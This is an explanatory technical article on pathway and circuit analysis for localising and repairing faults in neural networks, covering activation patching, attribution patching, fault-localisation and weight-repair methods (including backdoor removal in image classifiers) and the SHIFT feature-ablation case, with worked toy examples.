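# Pathway analysis for debugging and improving neural networks

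## What a pathway is and how it is used to find and fix a fault

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs match a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, so when it labels a duck as a boat, the mistake can't be traced to a line of code. Pathway analysis is a family of methods for tracing an answer to the internal parts, connected from input to output, that produced it.

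Researchers often trace pathways simply to learn how networks work. To debug a network, after tracing a wrong answer to certain parts, they must also show that altering those parts alters the answer, and then change the network without damaging what it already did well. The usual alternative is to train the whole network on more examples. This often helps, but it doesn't identify what was wrong.

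### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the new list becomes the input of the next layer. In the plainest kind of layer, every number in the new list comes from a neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and applies a simple bend to the total. A common bend is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

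activation = max(0, weights × inputs + constant)

The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. If the activation is zero for an input, the neuron adds nothing to the layers after it.

The network's final output is a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. An image classifier has a logit for each class of object and picks the class with the highest logit. A language model has a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

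Most current language models are transformers, a design that needs a few more terms. For every token in the text, a transformer carries along a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

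x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of what those tokens' streams contain to the current token's stream. The MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons much like the ones above. Because everything is added to the stream, researchers can roughly split a final logit into the amounts each head and block contributed.

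A component is a part of the network that researchers can measure and alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or one row of a weight matrix. Single neurons are often awkward to work with because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers sometimes use features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input, and it usually involves many neurons.

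### Neurons that fire together, neurons that contribute, and circuits

The word "pathway" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they rest on very different evidence.

*Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways* (Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé, 2019) uses the loosest meaning, in which a "neural pathway" is a group of neurons whose activations rise and fall together, whatever layer they are in. To find these groups, the researchers ran trained language-processing networks on a dataset, recorded the activations in a table with one row per example and one column per neuron, and applied principal component analysis. To find out what a group might be doing, they trained simple classifiers to predict known properties, such as whether a word has a capital letter, from the activations. They then checked whether the neurons that mattered to a classifier also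 had large weights in the group.

In a network that tags the names of people and organisations, one such pathway typically became active on capitalised words. It also became active on "van" and "de", the lower-case parts of some surnames, which Fiacco and colleagues read as a sign that the network had memorised the exceptions. But they didn't switch the pathway off to test its effect, so the evidence is only correlational. The correlations weren't strong either, as the best match between a pathway and a tested property across both tasks was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

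In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) define a pathway as the neurons that contribute most to the network's response to one input. A neuron's contribution is how much the output would change if its activation became zero. Computing this exactly requires rerunning the network once per neuron, so they estimate it by multiplying the activation by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes). The top-ranked neurons form the pathway.

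Khakzar and colleagues also give a good reason not to choose neurons by searching for the smallest set that still yields the same output: such a set can reproduce the output without being the route by which the full network reached it. On 1,000 photographs, they examined the sets that such searches kept from VGG-16, an image classifier. Many of the kept neurons had been inactive in the original run and became active only because the search had removed other neurons. These made up about 69% of the neurons kept by a search deliberately designed to go wrong, and about 8% of those kept by an earlier published method with its original starting values.

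A circuit is a pathway in the strictest sense. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the subgraph of components causally responsible for a specific behaviour. The behaviour usually covers a set of similar inputs, such as all the sentences in which the model must work out who received a gift. Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by altering components and observing the output. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the behaviour on its own. This is hard to measure because the result can depend on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model.

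Neurons that fire together on wrong answers may not cause the errors. Even a very active component may not matter because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a later layer can cancel its output. Correlation is enough to list candidate components, but someone debugging the network wants to know how changing each one would affect the error.

### From a pile of failures to a repair

The details vary a good deal from one project to the next, but the procedure runs roughly as follows.

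1. Collect failures. The developer gathers inputs on which the network goes wrong in the same way. These form the repair set, the inputs that the repair should correct. Similar inputs that the network handles correctly are just as useful, because they supply something to compare with.
2. Localise. Some scoring method ranks the components by how much they seem to contribute to the error, and the developer keeps the top few.
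3. Test by intervention. The developer alters those components, one at a time or together, and sees whether the error goes away.
4. Change something, either in the network or around it.
5. Check the result on the target task (including failures that played no part in the earlier steps), on the network's other abilities, and against a matched control, which is the same repair applied to an equal number of components chosen at random.

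Seth and colleagues summarise the circuit version as three steps: discover, evaluate and intervene. The check on other abilities has to include the cases that most resemble the failures. A network that mistakes ducks for boats would stop making that error if it never answered "boat" again, but it would then get every real boat wrong. The matched control tests whether the improvement came from the localisation or would have followed from the extra training anywhere in the network.

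### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces one component's activation with another value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the answer changes, the component mattered for that input.

The difficulty is choosing the replacement value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero, the obvious choice, has no special meaning for activations in general, though for a ReLU neuron it at least looks like "off". If a component outputs something near 5 on every input, the later layers will have adjusted to that during training. Setting the output to zero removes whatever information the component carried, but it also gives the later layers a value they have never received before. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is a little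 more principled, since the average is at least close to the values the later layers usually receive.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation, say the output of the MLP block in layer 10, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" goes up and the one for "Rome" goes down, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry that information.

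This method is better than ablation because researchers can choose which distinction to test. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the fact that they ask for a location, so none of these can account for the result. With an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the source, researchers could use the same procedure to search for the components that track language instead. The drawback is that the result depends on the contrast between the prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which different contrasts for the same task led to systematically different circuits.

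The direction of copying also matters. The run with the right answer is called clean, and the other is called corrupt. Copying a clean activation into the corrupt run (denoising) tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying a corrupt activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. The two tests often disagree. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupt run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still corrupt, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting just one of them in the clean run has no effect, because the other still produces the answer, so an experimenter who tried only noising would conclude that neither component matters.

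The second case occurs in real language models, where researchers have found backup heads that do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. An important head can therefore look less than a third as important as it is.

Patching one component normally affects every component after it. Path patching confines the change to one route through the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, recommends it for studying how components affect each other. When debugging, it might distinguish a head that sends the wrong answer straight to the output from one that passes bad information to a later head.

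To measure a patch's effect, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. This is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one ("Rome" minus "Paris"). Components add to logits, so a contribution of +2 means the same thing wherever it occurs. Measured as probability, that +2 might be a gain of 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where the model started. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that only damages the network tends to flatten all its scores, which looks like progress if the wrong answer was ahead. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of corruption method could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

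### A duck on the water

A tiny invented network shows how much hangs on these choices. It has two components, one that responds to a hull shape and one that responds to water, each with an activation between 0 and 1. Its score for "boat" is

score = 2 × hull + 3 × water − 2.5

and a positive score means boat. Now it receives a picture of a duck on a lake. The hull component gives 0.2 (a duck is a bit hull-shaped) and the water component gives 1. The score is 0.4 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.9, so the network labels the duck a boat. Localisation is easy here, since the water component contributes 3.0 and the hull component only 0.4.

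The natural test is to set water to zero. The duck's score falls to −2.1, which is correct. But the score for an ordinary boat on a lake, with hull 1 and water 1, also falls, from 2.5 to −0.5, so the network no longer recognises it. A repair set containing only ducks would miss this error and show complete success.

If we instead set water to its average, say 0.5, the network classifies both pictures correctly, scoring the duck −0.6 and the boat 1.0. Two more pictures make the comparison fairer: a boat in dry dock (hull 1, water 0) and a boat in fog, whose hull is hard to make out (hull 0.4, water 1).

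| Picture | Original score | Water set to 0 | Water set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 0.9 (wrong) | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Boat on a lake | 2.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 |
| Boat in dry dock | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 |
| Boat in fog | 1.3 | −1.7 (wrong) | −0.2 (wrong) |

With water at zero, the formula becomes 2 × hull − 2.5. Since hull never exceeds 1, the detector can no longer classify anything as a boat. Training set the constant to −2.5 using examples in which boats usually appeared with water, so removing water without adjusting the constant breaks the detector. It classifies the duck correctly only because it now classifies everything as "not a boat".

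Using the average avoids that failure, because it leaves in place the typical amount that the constant was there to offset. It also corrects the error on the boat in dry dock, but it introduces an error on the boat in fog, which the original network got right by relying on the water. Water was decent evidence for boats, and the fault was that the network gave it too much weight. Removing a cue that is sometimes useful will nearly always cause new errors, and they will occur on inputs that a repair set of ducks doesn't contain.

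Suppose the experimenter instead patches in the water activation from a picture of the same duck on a lawn, where it is 0. The score is −2.1, the same as with zero ablation, but here it shows what the network would do if the duck were on grass. It doesn't show whether the network can work without its water component, so shipping the patched network as the repair is a mistake.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

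Patching needs a fresh run of the network for every component, and more still for every edge, meaning a connection from one component to another. A large model has far too many edges for that. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (clean activation of u − corrupt activation of u) · gradient of the metric at the input to v

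The first factor is the change in u's output between the two runs. The second is how strongly the metric, such as the logit difference, responds to small changes in v's input. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the method. It subtracts in the opposite order and then drops the sign, which does not change the ranking. The method takes two forward runs and one backward pass, the standard computation that produces all the gradients at once.

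It is only an approximation, because it measures the slope at one point and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the corrupt value. The slope is constant in the boat formula, so the estimate is exact. Moving the duck from water (1) to lawn (0) gives (1 − 0) × 3 = 3.0, and the score does drop by 3.0. But if we add a ReLU to the output, so that negative scores become zero, the estimate for the duck is too high. Its output is now 0.9 and falls to 0 without the water, a drop of 0.9 instead of the estimated 3.0. For the boat in dry dock, the estimate is too low. Its score of −0.5 becomes an output of 0, where the ReLU is flat and the gradient is zero, so the formula gives water no importance, even though adding water would raise the output to 2.5.

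A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean values (the "integrated gradients" version). For the duck, the slope is 3 only when water exceeds 0.7, which covers 30% of the path, so the average slope is 0.9 and the estimate is correct. Each extra point requires another backward pass.

Syed and colleagues compared the plain version's scores with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two agreed rather poorly (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), and the estimates tended to be about twice too large. Even so, the method did better on average than a slower search based on real patching at recovering circuits that researchers had earlier worked out by hand. A rough ranking is apparently often enough to find the relevant parts of the network. On the documentation task, running the slower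 search on what the estimate had kept improved the results further, and Syed and colleagues recommend that order. It seems sensible for debugging too, with gradients producing a shortlist and interventions testing it before anyone changes the weights.

### What to change

The least invasive change is to alter activations while the network runs. An extra line of code multiplies the chosen component's output by a factor, such as 0 to remove it, 0.5 to weaken it or 1.5 to strengthen it. The weights don't change, so the developer can undo the edit at any time. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers set the neurons that activate selectively on Chinese to zero, and the model switched its output to English. They also warn of the risk shown in the duck example, that removing a component with several functions removes all of those functions.

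In restricted fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further but updates only the weights of the selected components and freezes the rest. The training objective often has two parts, one that rewards the corrected behaviour and one that penalises changes to everything else. In the boat network, suppose the developer freezes the hull weight and lets training adjust only the water weight and the constant. Training could then produce 2 × hull + 1 × water − 1.5, which gets all four pictures right, though the duck's score of −0.1 is close to the cutoff. This works because the network can still use the water, but relies on it less. Zhang and colleagues note that if the selected components are the wrong ones, training may fail to correct the behaviour or may shift it to other parts of the network.

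A less precise option is to add training data, using the pathway only to diagnose the fault. If water drives the error, the training pictures probably had too few ducks on lakes and too few boats on land. The developer can add some and retrain the entire network without having to decide which weights to change. But the retrained network may rely on some new shortcut rather than on hulls, so the developer should repeat the localisation afterwards.

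The developer can instead leave the network unchanged and use the pathway as a warning signal. A monitor might flag every picture labelled "boat" in which water contributes more than five times as much as hull. It would flag the duck (3.0 against 0.4) but not the boat in fog (3.0 against 0.8). It would also flag a boat in thicker fog, so the choice of threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. Someone also has to decide what to do with flagged pictures.

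## Faulty pathways in image classifiers

Spectrum-based fault localisation helps engineers find bugs in conventional programs by recording which lines of code run in each test. A line that runs in most of the failing tests but few of the passing ones is a sensible place to look for the bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) adapts this technique to image classifiers. Its method, NP-SBFL, treats neurons like lines of code and looks for chains of suspicious neurons running from input to output.

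The analogy is imperfect because a line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas a network computes every neuron on every input, and many active neurons have little effect on the answer. So the method first needs a rule for deciding which neurons an answer depended on. The rule comes from *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for neuron path coverage. Software testers often count how many of the possible routes through a program their tests have taken, and Xie and colleagues wanted an equivalent count for networks. Their equivalent of a route is the critical decision path, which consists of the neurons in each layer that contribute most to the answer on one input.

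### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To measure those contributions, both groups use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the logit of the predicted class and divides that number among the neurons in the layer below, then among the neurons in the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's share is

R_j = Σ_k (x_j · w_jk / Σ_i x_i · w_ik) · R_k

Here x_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is the weight from j to neuron k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that k has already received. The fraction is j's share of the total input to k.

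Suppose the logit for "boat" is 10 and two neurons feed it. One has activation 2 and weight 4, so it contributes 8. The other has activation 1 and weight 2, so it contributes 2. These contributions are the neurons' relevances. The method then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in the same way, so the total stays at 10 in every layer. A neuron that lowers the logit gets negative relevance, and a neuron with zero activation gets none.

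In a ReLU network without bias terms, this rule gives exactly the activation-times-gradient estimate that Khakzar and colleagues used to pick pathways. It can also produce very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with relevance 1, the denominator is only 0.1, so their relevances are 30 and −29.

The critical neurons in each layer are the smallest set whose summed relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output. With an output of 10 and α = 0.7, the threshold is 7. If the relevances in a layer are 5, 3, 1.5, 1 and −0.5, the first two neurons are enough (5 + 3 = 8). Raising α to 0.9 would add the third.

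Xie and colleagues found that images of the same class tend to share similar paths and that masking the outputs along a path changed the prediction in 98.9% of cases on average. This suggests that the paths contain relevant neurons, whereas some other selection rules pick irrelevant ones. But the test is crude, because masking the largest contributors in every layer leaves the network little information for classifying the image.

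### Scoring a path by its failures

A scoring formula now compares how often each path is active when the network fails and when it succeeds. One common choice is the Ochiai formula:

score = failing inputs with the path active / √(all failing inputs × all inputs with the path active)

Suppose a classifier gets 10 test images wrong and 90 right. Path A is active for 8 of the failing images and 20 of the passing ones. Path B is active for 6 of the failing images and only 2 of the passing ones.

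A: 8 / √(10 × 28) = 0.48

B: 6 / √(10 × 8) = 0.67

B is inactive in four of the failures but still ranks higher than A, because the network fails on 6 of the 8 images that activate B. A is active in 28 images, and the network classifies most of them correctly.

Hashemifar and colleagues also tried two other formulas. Tarantula divides the proportion of failing inputs that activate the path by the sum of that proportion and the proportion of passing inputs that activate it. Barinel is the proportion of activating inputs that fail. Both give the maximum score of 1 to a path that is active in a single failing image and no passing ones. Ochiai gives that path 0.32, which seems better, since one failure could easily be a coincidence.

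NP-SBFL applies the formula to single neurons rather than whole paths. It keeps the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer and then links them into a path, so the linked neurons may never have been active together. For example, one neuron in layer 1 might be active only in failing images 1 to 5, and one in layer 2 only in failing images 6 to 10. Each scores 5 / √(10 × 5) = 0.71, which is higher than either path above, but the pair would score zero as a path because no image activates both.

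### Creating images that activate the path

To check whether a suspect path leads to errors, Hashemifar and colleagues start with an image that the network classifies correctly. They alter its pixels until the suspect neurons become strongly active, then see whether the network's label changes. The standard way to alter the pixels is gradient ascent, which computes how each pixel affects the chosen activations, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises them, and repeats.

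Raising a neuron in one layer can easily lower another somewhere else on the path. Multi-stage gradient ascent therefore works through the layers in order and tries to keep the earlier ones active. If a_l is the summed activation of the suspicious neurons in layer l, the quantity to maximise at that layer is

a_l + Σ (a_m − |a_l − a_m|), summed over every layer m up to and including l

The subtracted term penalises imbalance between layers. With two layers, the formula becomes 2a₂ + a₁ − |a₂ − a₁|. Activations of 0 in the first layer and 6 in the second give 12 − 6 = 6, whereas 3 in each gives 9. Without the penalty, the unbalanced path would score higher, 12 to 9, even though its first layer is inactive.

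### What the detection rate measures

Hashemifar and colleagues tested the method on six networks, all tiny by current standards. Three were fully connected networks with 18,680 to 27,420 parameters. They were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reached at least 95% accuracy. The other three were convolutional networks with up to 1.25 million parameters. They were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and reached 70% to 76%. The researchers set α to 0.7 and flagged 1, 5 or 10 neurons per layer for MNIST and 10, 30 or 50 for CIFAR-10.

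NP-SBFL's headline fault detection rate is 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that scores neurons without first checking their relevance. But the two figures use different formulas, Tarantula for NP-SBFL and Ochiai for DeepFault. When both methods use Tarantula, NP-SBFL does better, averaging 97% against 34%, but when both use Ochiai, DeepFault does better, averaging 90% against about 61%.

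The detection rate seems to be the share of misclassified images in which the suspect path was active, which fits the published numbers. It is not the share of altered images that fooled the network, because DeepFault with Ochiai scored 100% on the largest CIFAR-10 network even though that network still classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly. A path apparently counts as active if at least one flagged neuron fires in each layer. With ten flagged neurons in MNIST layers of 20 to 30, nearly any image meets this condition, and every method scored above 99%.

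A more useful figure is the network's accuracy on the altered images, where lower means more failures. Averaged over the three networks and three values of k for each dataset, the results look like this:

| Method | MNIST, Tarantula | MNIST, Ochiai | CIFAR-10, Tarantula | CIFAR-10, Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | 59% | 64% | 66% | 79% |
| NP-SBFL, ordinary gradient ascent | 62% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
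| NP-SBFL, multi-stage gradient ascent | 35% | 33% | 32% | 21% |

Both versions of NP-SBFL choose neurons in the same way but alter the image differently. Choosing neurons by relevance made little difference with Tarantula and a moderate one with Ochiai. Most of the improvement came with the multi-stage ascent, so it is probably due more to a better way of altering images than to better localisation. The comparison is rough because the methods used different step sizes and limits on the alterations. On MNIST, the multi-stage images had 1.4 to 2.2 times as much total pixel change as DeepFault's, and larger changes tend to fool a network more often whichever neurons they target.

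All of these failures are synthetic. They reveal ways to fool the network, which is useful to someone worried about attacks, but a path that causes errors when driven to an extreme may be harmless on ordinary pictures. Each CIFAR-10 network also made natural errors, misclassifying more than 2,300 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. These errors can supply the counts for the scores, but Hashemifar and colleagues didn't test whether the flagged neurons had caused them.

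NP-SBFL does report rank correlations of at least 0.90 between activating the suspect path and failing, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the failure measure is the detection rate above, some of the correlation is automatic, since a path that is active in nearly every altered image will be active in nearly every misclassified one. Even a genuine correlation wouldn't show that the path causes the failures, because altering an image changes many activations outside the path. A direct test would ablate the path's neurons on natural images that the network gets wrong, with an equal number of random neurons ablated as a control. NP-SBFL doesn't run this test or repair the network.

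### Masking filters while the network runs

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) intervened on the network itself in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*. The components in their analysis are mostly filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image to detect local patterns.

They build a separate graph for each class, starting from its output score. For every neuron in the last hidden layer, they cut its connection to the score and measure the average change in the score over a set of images. If the score falls significantly (at the 5% level), they mark the neuron as necessary. If it rises, they mark the neuron as noisy. They then move down a layer and cut only the connections that lead to necessary neurons, so they don't have to test every connection. Weakening the connections instead of cutting them gave nearly the same graphs,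 with 98% to 100% of the neurons appearing in every run.

The necessary neurons seem to matter. Ahmad and colleagues masked less than 20% of a class's critical neurons in four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and accuracy on that class dropped sharply.

To repair the network, the developer masks some of the filters on the noisy list for a class while the network runs, without retraining it. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier and on ten animal classes in the ImageNet networks. They report that it improved class predictions and corrected some wrong ones, but they plot the gains as curves without giving numbers.

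It isn't clear how to use such a repair on a new picture, because the mask for "wolf" is meant for pictures of wolves, and the user doesn't yet know whether the picture shows one. Removing the filters in the mask raises the wolf score for wolves, but it may well raise it for huskies too. Measuring accuracy only on wolf pictures wouldn't detect this.

### Solving for new weights

An older approach, *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), solves a set of inequalities to find permanent changes to the weights. To repair a hidden layer, Usman and colleagues first establish what correct behaviour looks like there. They record which neurons are on and off for many correctly classified images, then use decision trees to find patterns that images of one class share, such as "neuron 2 off, neuron 3 on". When the network misclassifies an image of that class, any neuron that breaks the pattern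 may be faulty.

The next step is to find the connections into each suspect that carry more signal on failing images than on passing ones. The weight of each such connection gets an unknown correction δ, and an off-the-shelf solver searches for values of δ that restore the pattern on the failing images and preserve it on the passing ones.

Their worked example has a neuron that should be off but receives 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875, which is positive, so it is on. Localisation picks the weight of −1.5. The solver therefore needs

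2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0

which holds for any δ below about −0.32. It chooses −0.4, the weight becomes −1.9, and the neuron's total falls to −0.225. The neuron switches off and the network gives the right label. The constraints from passing images hold as well, so the repair doesn't disturb them.

The pattern keeps the problem small because the solver can ignore every layer after the one it is repairing. However, the pattern is only a regularity in the data, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Usman and colleagues also built a version for the last layer that doesn't use patterns. Its constraints require the correct class to have the highest score.

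They tested both versions on three kinds of fault: ordinary errors, backdoors and adversarial examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a mark to some training images, here a white square in the corner, and gives them all the same label, so that the network learns to output that label for any image with the square. Adversarial examples are images with small pixel changes calculated to cause a mistake. The table gives the change in accuracy on the faulty inputs in percentage points, with the change on clean images in brackets.

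| Fault | Hidden-layer repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, MNIST | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary errors, CIFAR-10 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Backdoor, MNIST | +1.81 (−0.01) | +45.56 (−3.11) |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | +0.81 (+0.02) | +3.77 (−0.61) |
| Adversarial examples, MNIST | +3.87 (−4.15) | +10.40 (−3.14) |
| Adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | +0.34 (−0.07) | +0.27 (−0.27) |

The only large gain came from repairing the MNIST backdoor, which raised accuracy on marked images from 10.38% to 55.94%. That repair changed only the last layer and did not use activation patterns. The pattern-based repair gained 3.87 points on adversarial digits but lost 4.15 on clean ones, which is a poor trade unless attacks are common. Gains on ordinary errors were close to zero, and a second, more accurate MNIST network improved by just 0.02 points.

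Even these figures slightly overstate how well the method works. It produces a separate repaired network for each class and then combines them. Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining them and reported whichever did best on the test images.

### Searching for new weights

SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produced much larger improvements. It ranks components by approximate Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution across all possible orders of adding the components to the network. If either of two components alone is enough for an answer, the one added first gets the credit, so each has a value of one half. Ablating them one at a time would give both a value of zero.

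A real network has far too many possible orders to compute them all. Sun and colleagues use an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares activations with those on a set of reference images and needs only one backward pass. To locate a backdoor, they run the same marked image through the faulty network and a clean copy from before the attack. They suspect the layers whose values differ most between the two networks, and select the neurons with the largest differences within those layers.

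The repair works by trial and error and needs no gradients. The program draws a batch of random changes to the selected neurons' weights and scores each one. It then draws the next batch closer to the best candidates and learns which weights should change together. The score penalises any remaining faulty behaviour, lost accuracy, activations far from those on clean images, and large weight changes.

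On a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, the mark that triggers it originally worked 97.25% of the time. SHARPEN cut this rate by 99.12%, to just under 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.1% to about 85.6%. On a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the same kind of repair nearly eliminated the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to about 80%. SHARPEN's backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average, compared with 486 seconds for the quickest of five competing methods.

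Sun and colleagues also repeated the search on random neurons, a matched control that the other methods in this section lack, and on the lowest-ranked neurons. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, searching random neurons reduced the success rate by 0.51% and searching the lowest-ranked reduced it by 0.05%, compared with 99.12% for the top-ranked. For adversarial examples, the reductions were 0.48%, 0.66% and 95.00%. These results are good evidence that the search needs the right neurons. However, the description doesn't specify whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, so some of the advantage could come from picking the right layer.

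The gap was smaller for unfairness, which they measured as the difference between a network's predictions for different demographic groups. In a network that predicts income from census data, repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced unfairness between racial groups by 90.80%, and repairing random neurons reduced it by 36.36%. Perhaps the bias was spread across more of the network than the backdoor was.

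The adversarial result is also limited because the test images came from attacks on the original network, and an attacker could calculate new ones against the repaired weights. Sun and colleagues didn't try to repair ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a duck as a boat, where NNrepair had gained at most 0.20 points. For those mistakes, developers usually have no clean copy of the network to compare against. A developer who still has a clean copy of a backdoored network could use that copy instead of repairing the network.

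## Removing an irrelevant cue from a text classifier

Sometimes a developer can't tell from the training data which of two rules a network has learned. If every boat in the training pictures were on water and everything else were on land, a network that only detected water would get every picture right, and the developer would have no failures to collect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a similar case from text and repaired the network with a method called SHIFT. They had no clean copy of the network to compare with, and they used no examples on which the two rules gave different answers.

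The text came from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but gave it only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every label right by telling men from women. They then tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, where gender doesn't help predict profession.

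The researchers used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and kept its weights fixed. They averaged its second-to-last-layer activations over all the tokens in each biography, then trained a linear classifier (one weight per averaged activation, plus a constant) on these averages. On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, with women labelled as nurses and men as professors.

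### Splitting an activation into features

Removing the neurons that detect gender requires identifying them among the neurons that drive the classifier. Marks and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest effects and couldn't tell what most of them did. One seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers, but it was unclear whether this helped to detect gender or profession. The usual explanation is that a language model represents many more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons.

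A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each f is how active that feature is on the current input. The vector b is the same for every input, and the error term ε is what the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error and the sum of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

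A made-up activation of only two numbers, (3.3, 1.5), shows why this helps. Suppose two features are active, each with a value of 2. The "female pronoun" feature points in the direction (1, 0) and the "nursing" feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out b, the sum is

(3.3, 1.5) = 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.1)

Suppose the score for "nurse" is the first neuron's activation plus half the second's, which gives 4.05. The pronoun feature contributes 2 of this, the nursing feature another 2, and the error 0.05. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the pronoun feature's contribution, but also 1.2 of the nursing feature's, and the score drops to 0.75. Setting the pronoun feature to zero instead leaves activations of (1.3, 1.5) and a score of 2.05, which includes all of the nursing feature's contribution.

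Marks and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer) and for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each autoencoder had roughly 33,000 features, 64 times the number of values in the activation. The errors, which are the parts of the activations that the features don't capture, accounted for 1% to 15% of their variation. They added the error back when they ran the model so that splitting the activation didn't itself change the answer. But a person can't interpret the error, and if it contains information about gender, ablating features won't remove that information.

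### Finding, judging and removing the features

SHIFT starts by estimating how much the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, would change if a feature's activation became zero:

effect ≈ average gradient × (0 − activation)

The average covers ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, as in the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching. The researchers summed each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged these sums over the biographies, and kept the 67 features that scored above a threshold. They also estimated the connections between these features to draw a circuit, but the repair requires only the list of features.

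Next, they judged each feature by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, with the 55 features still removed.

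The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%, which is chance. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
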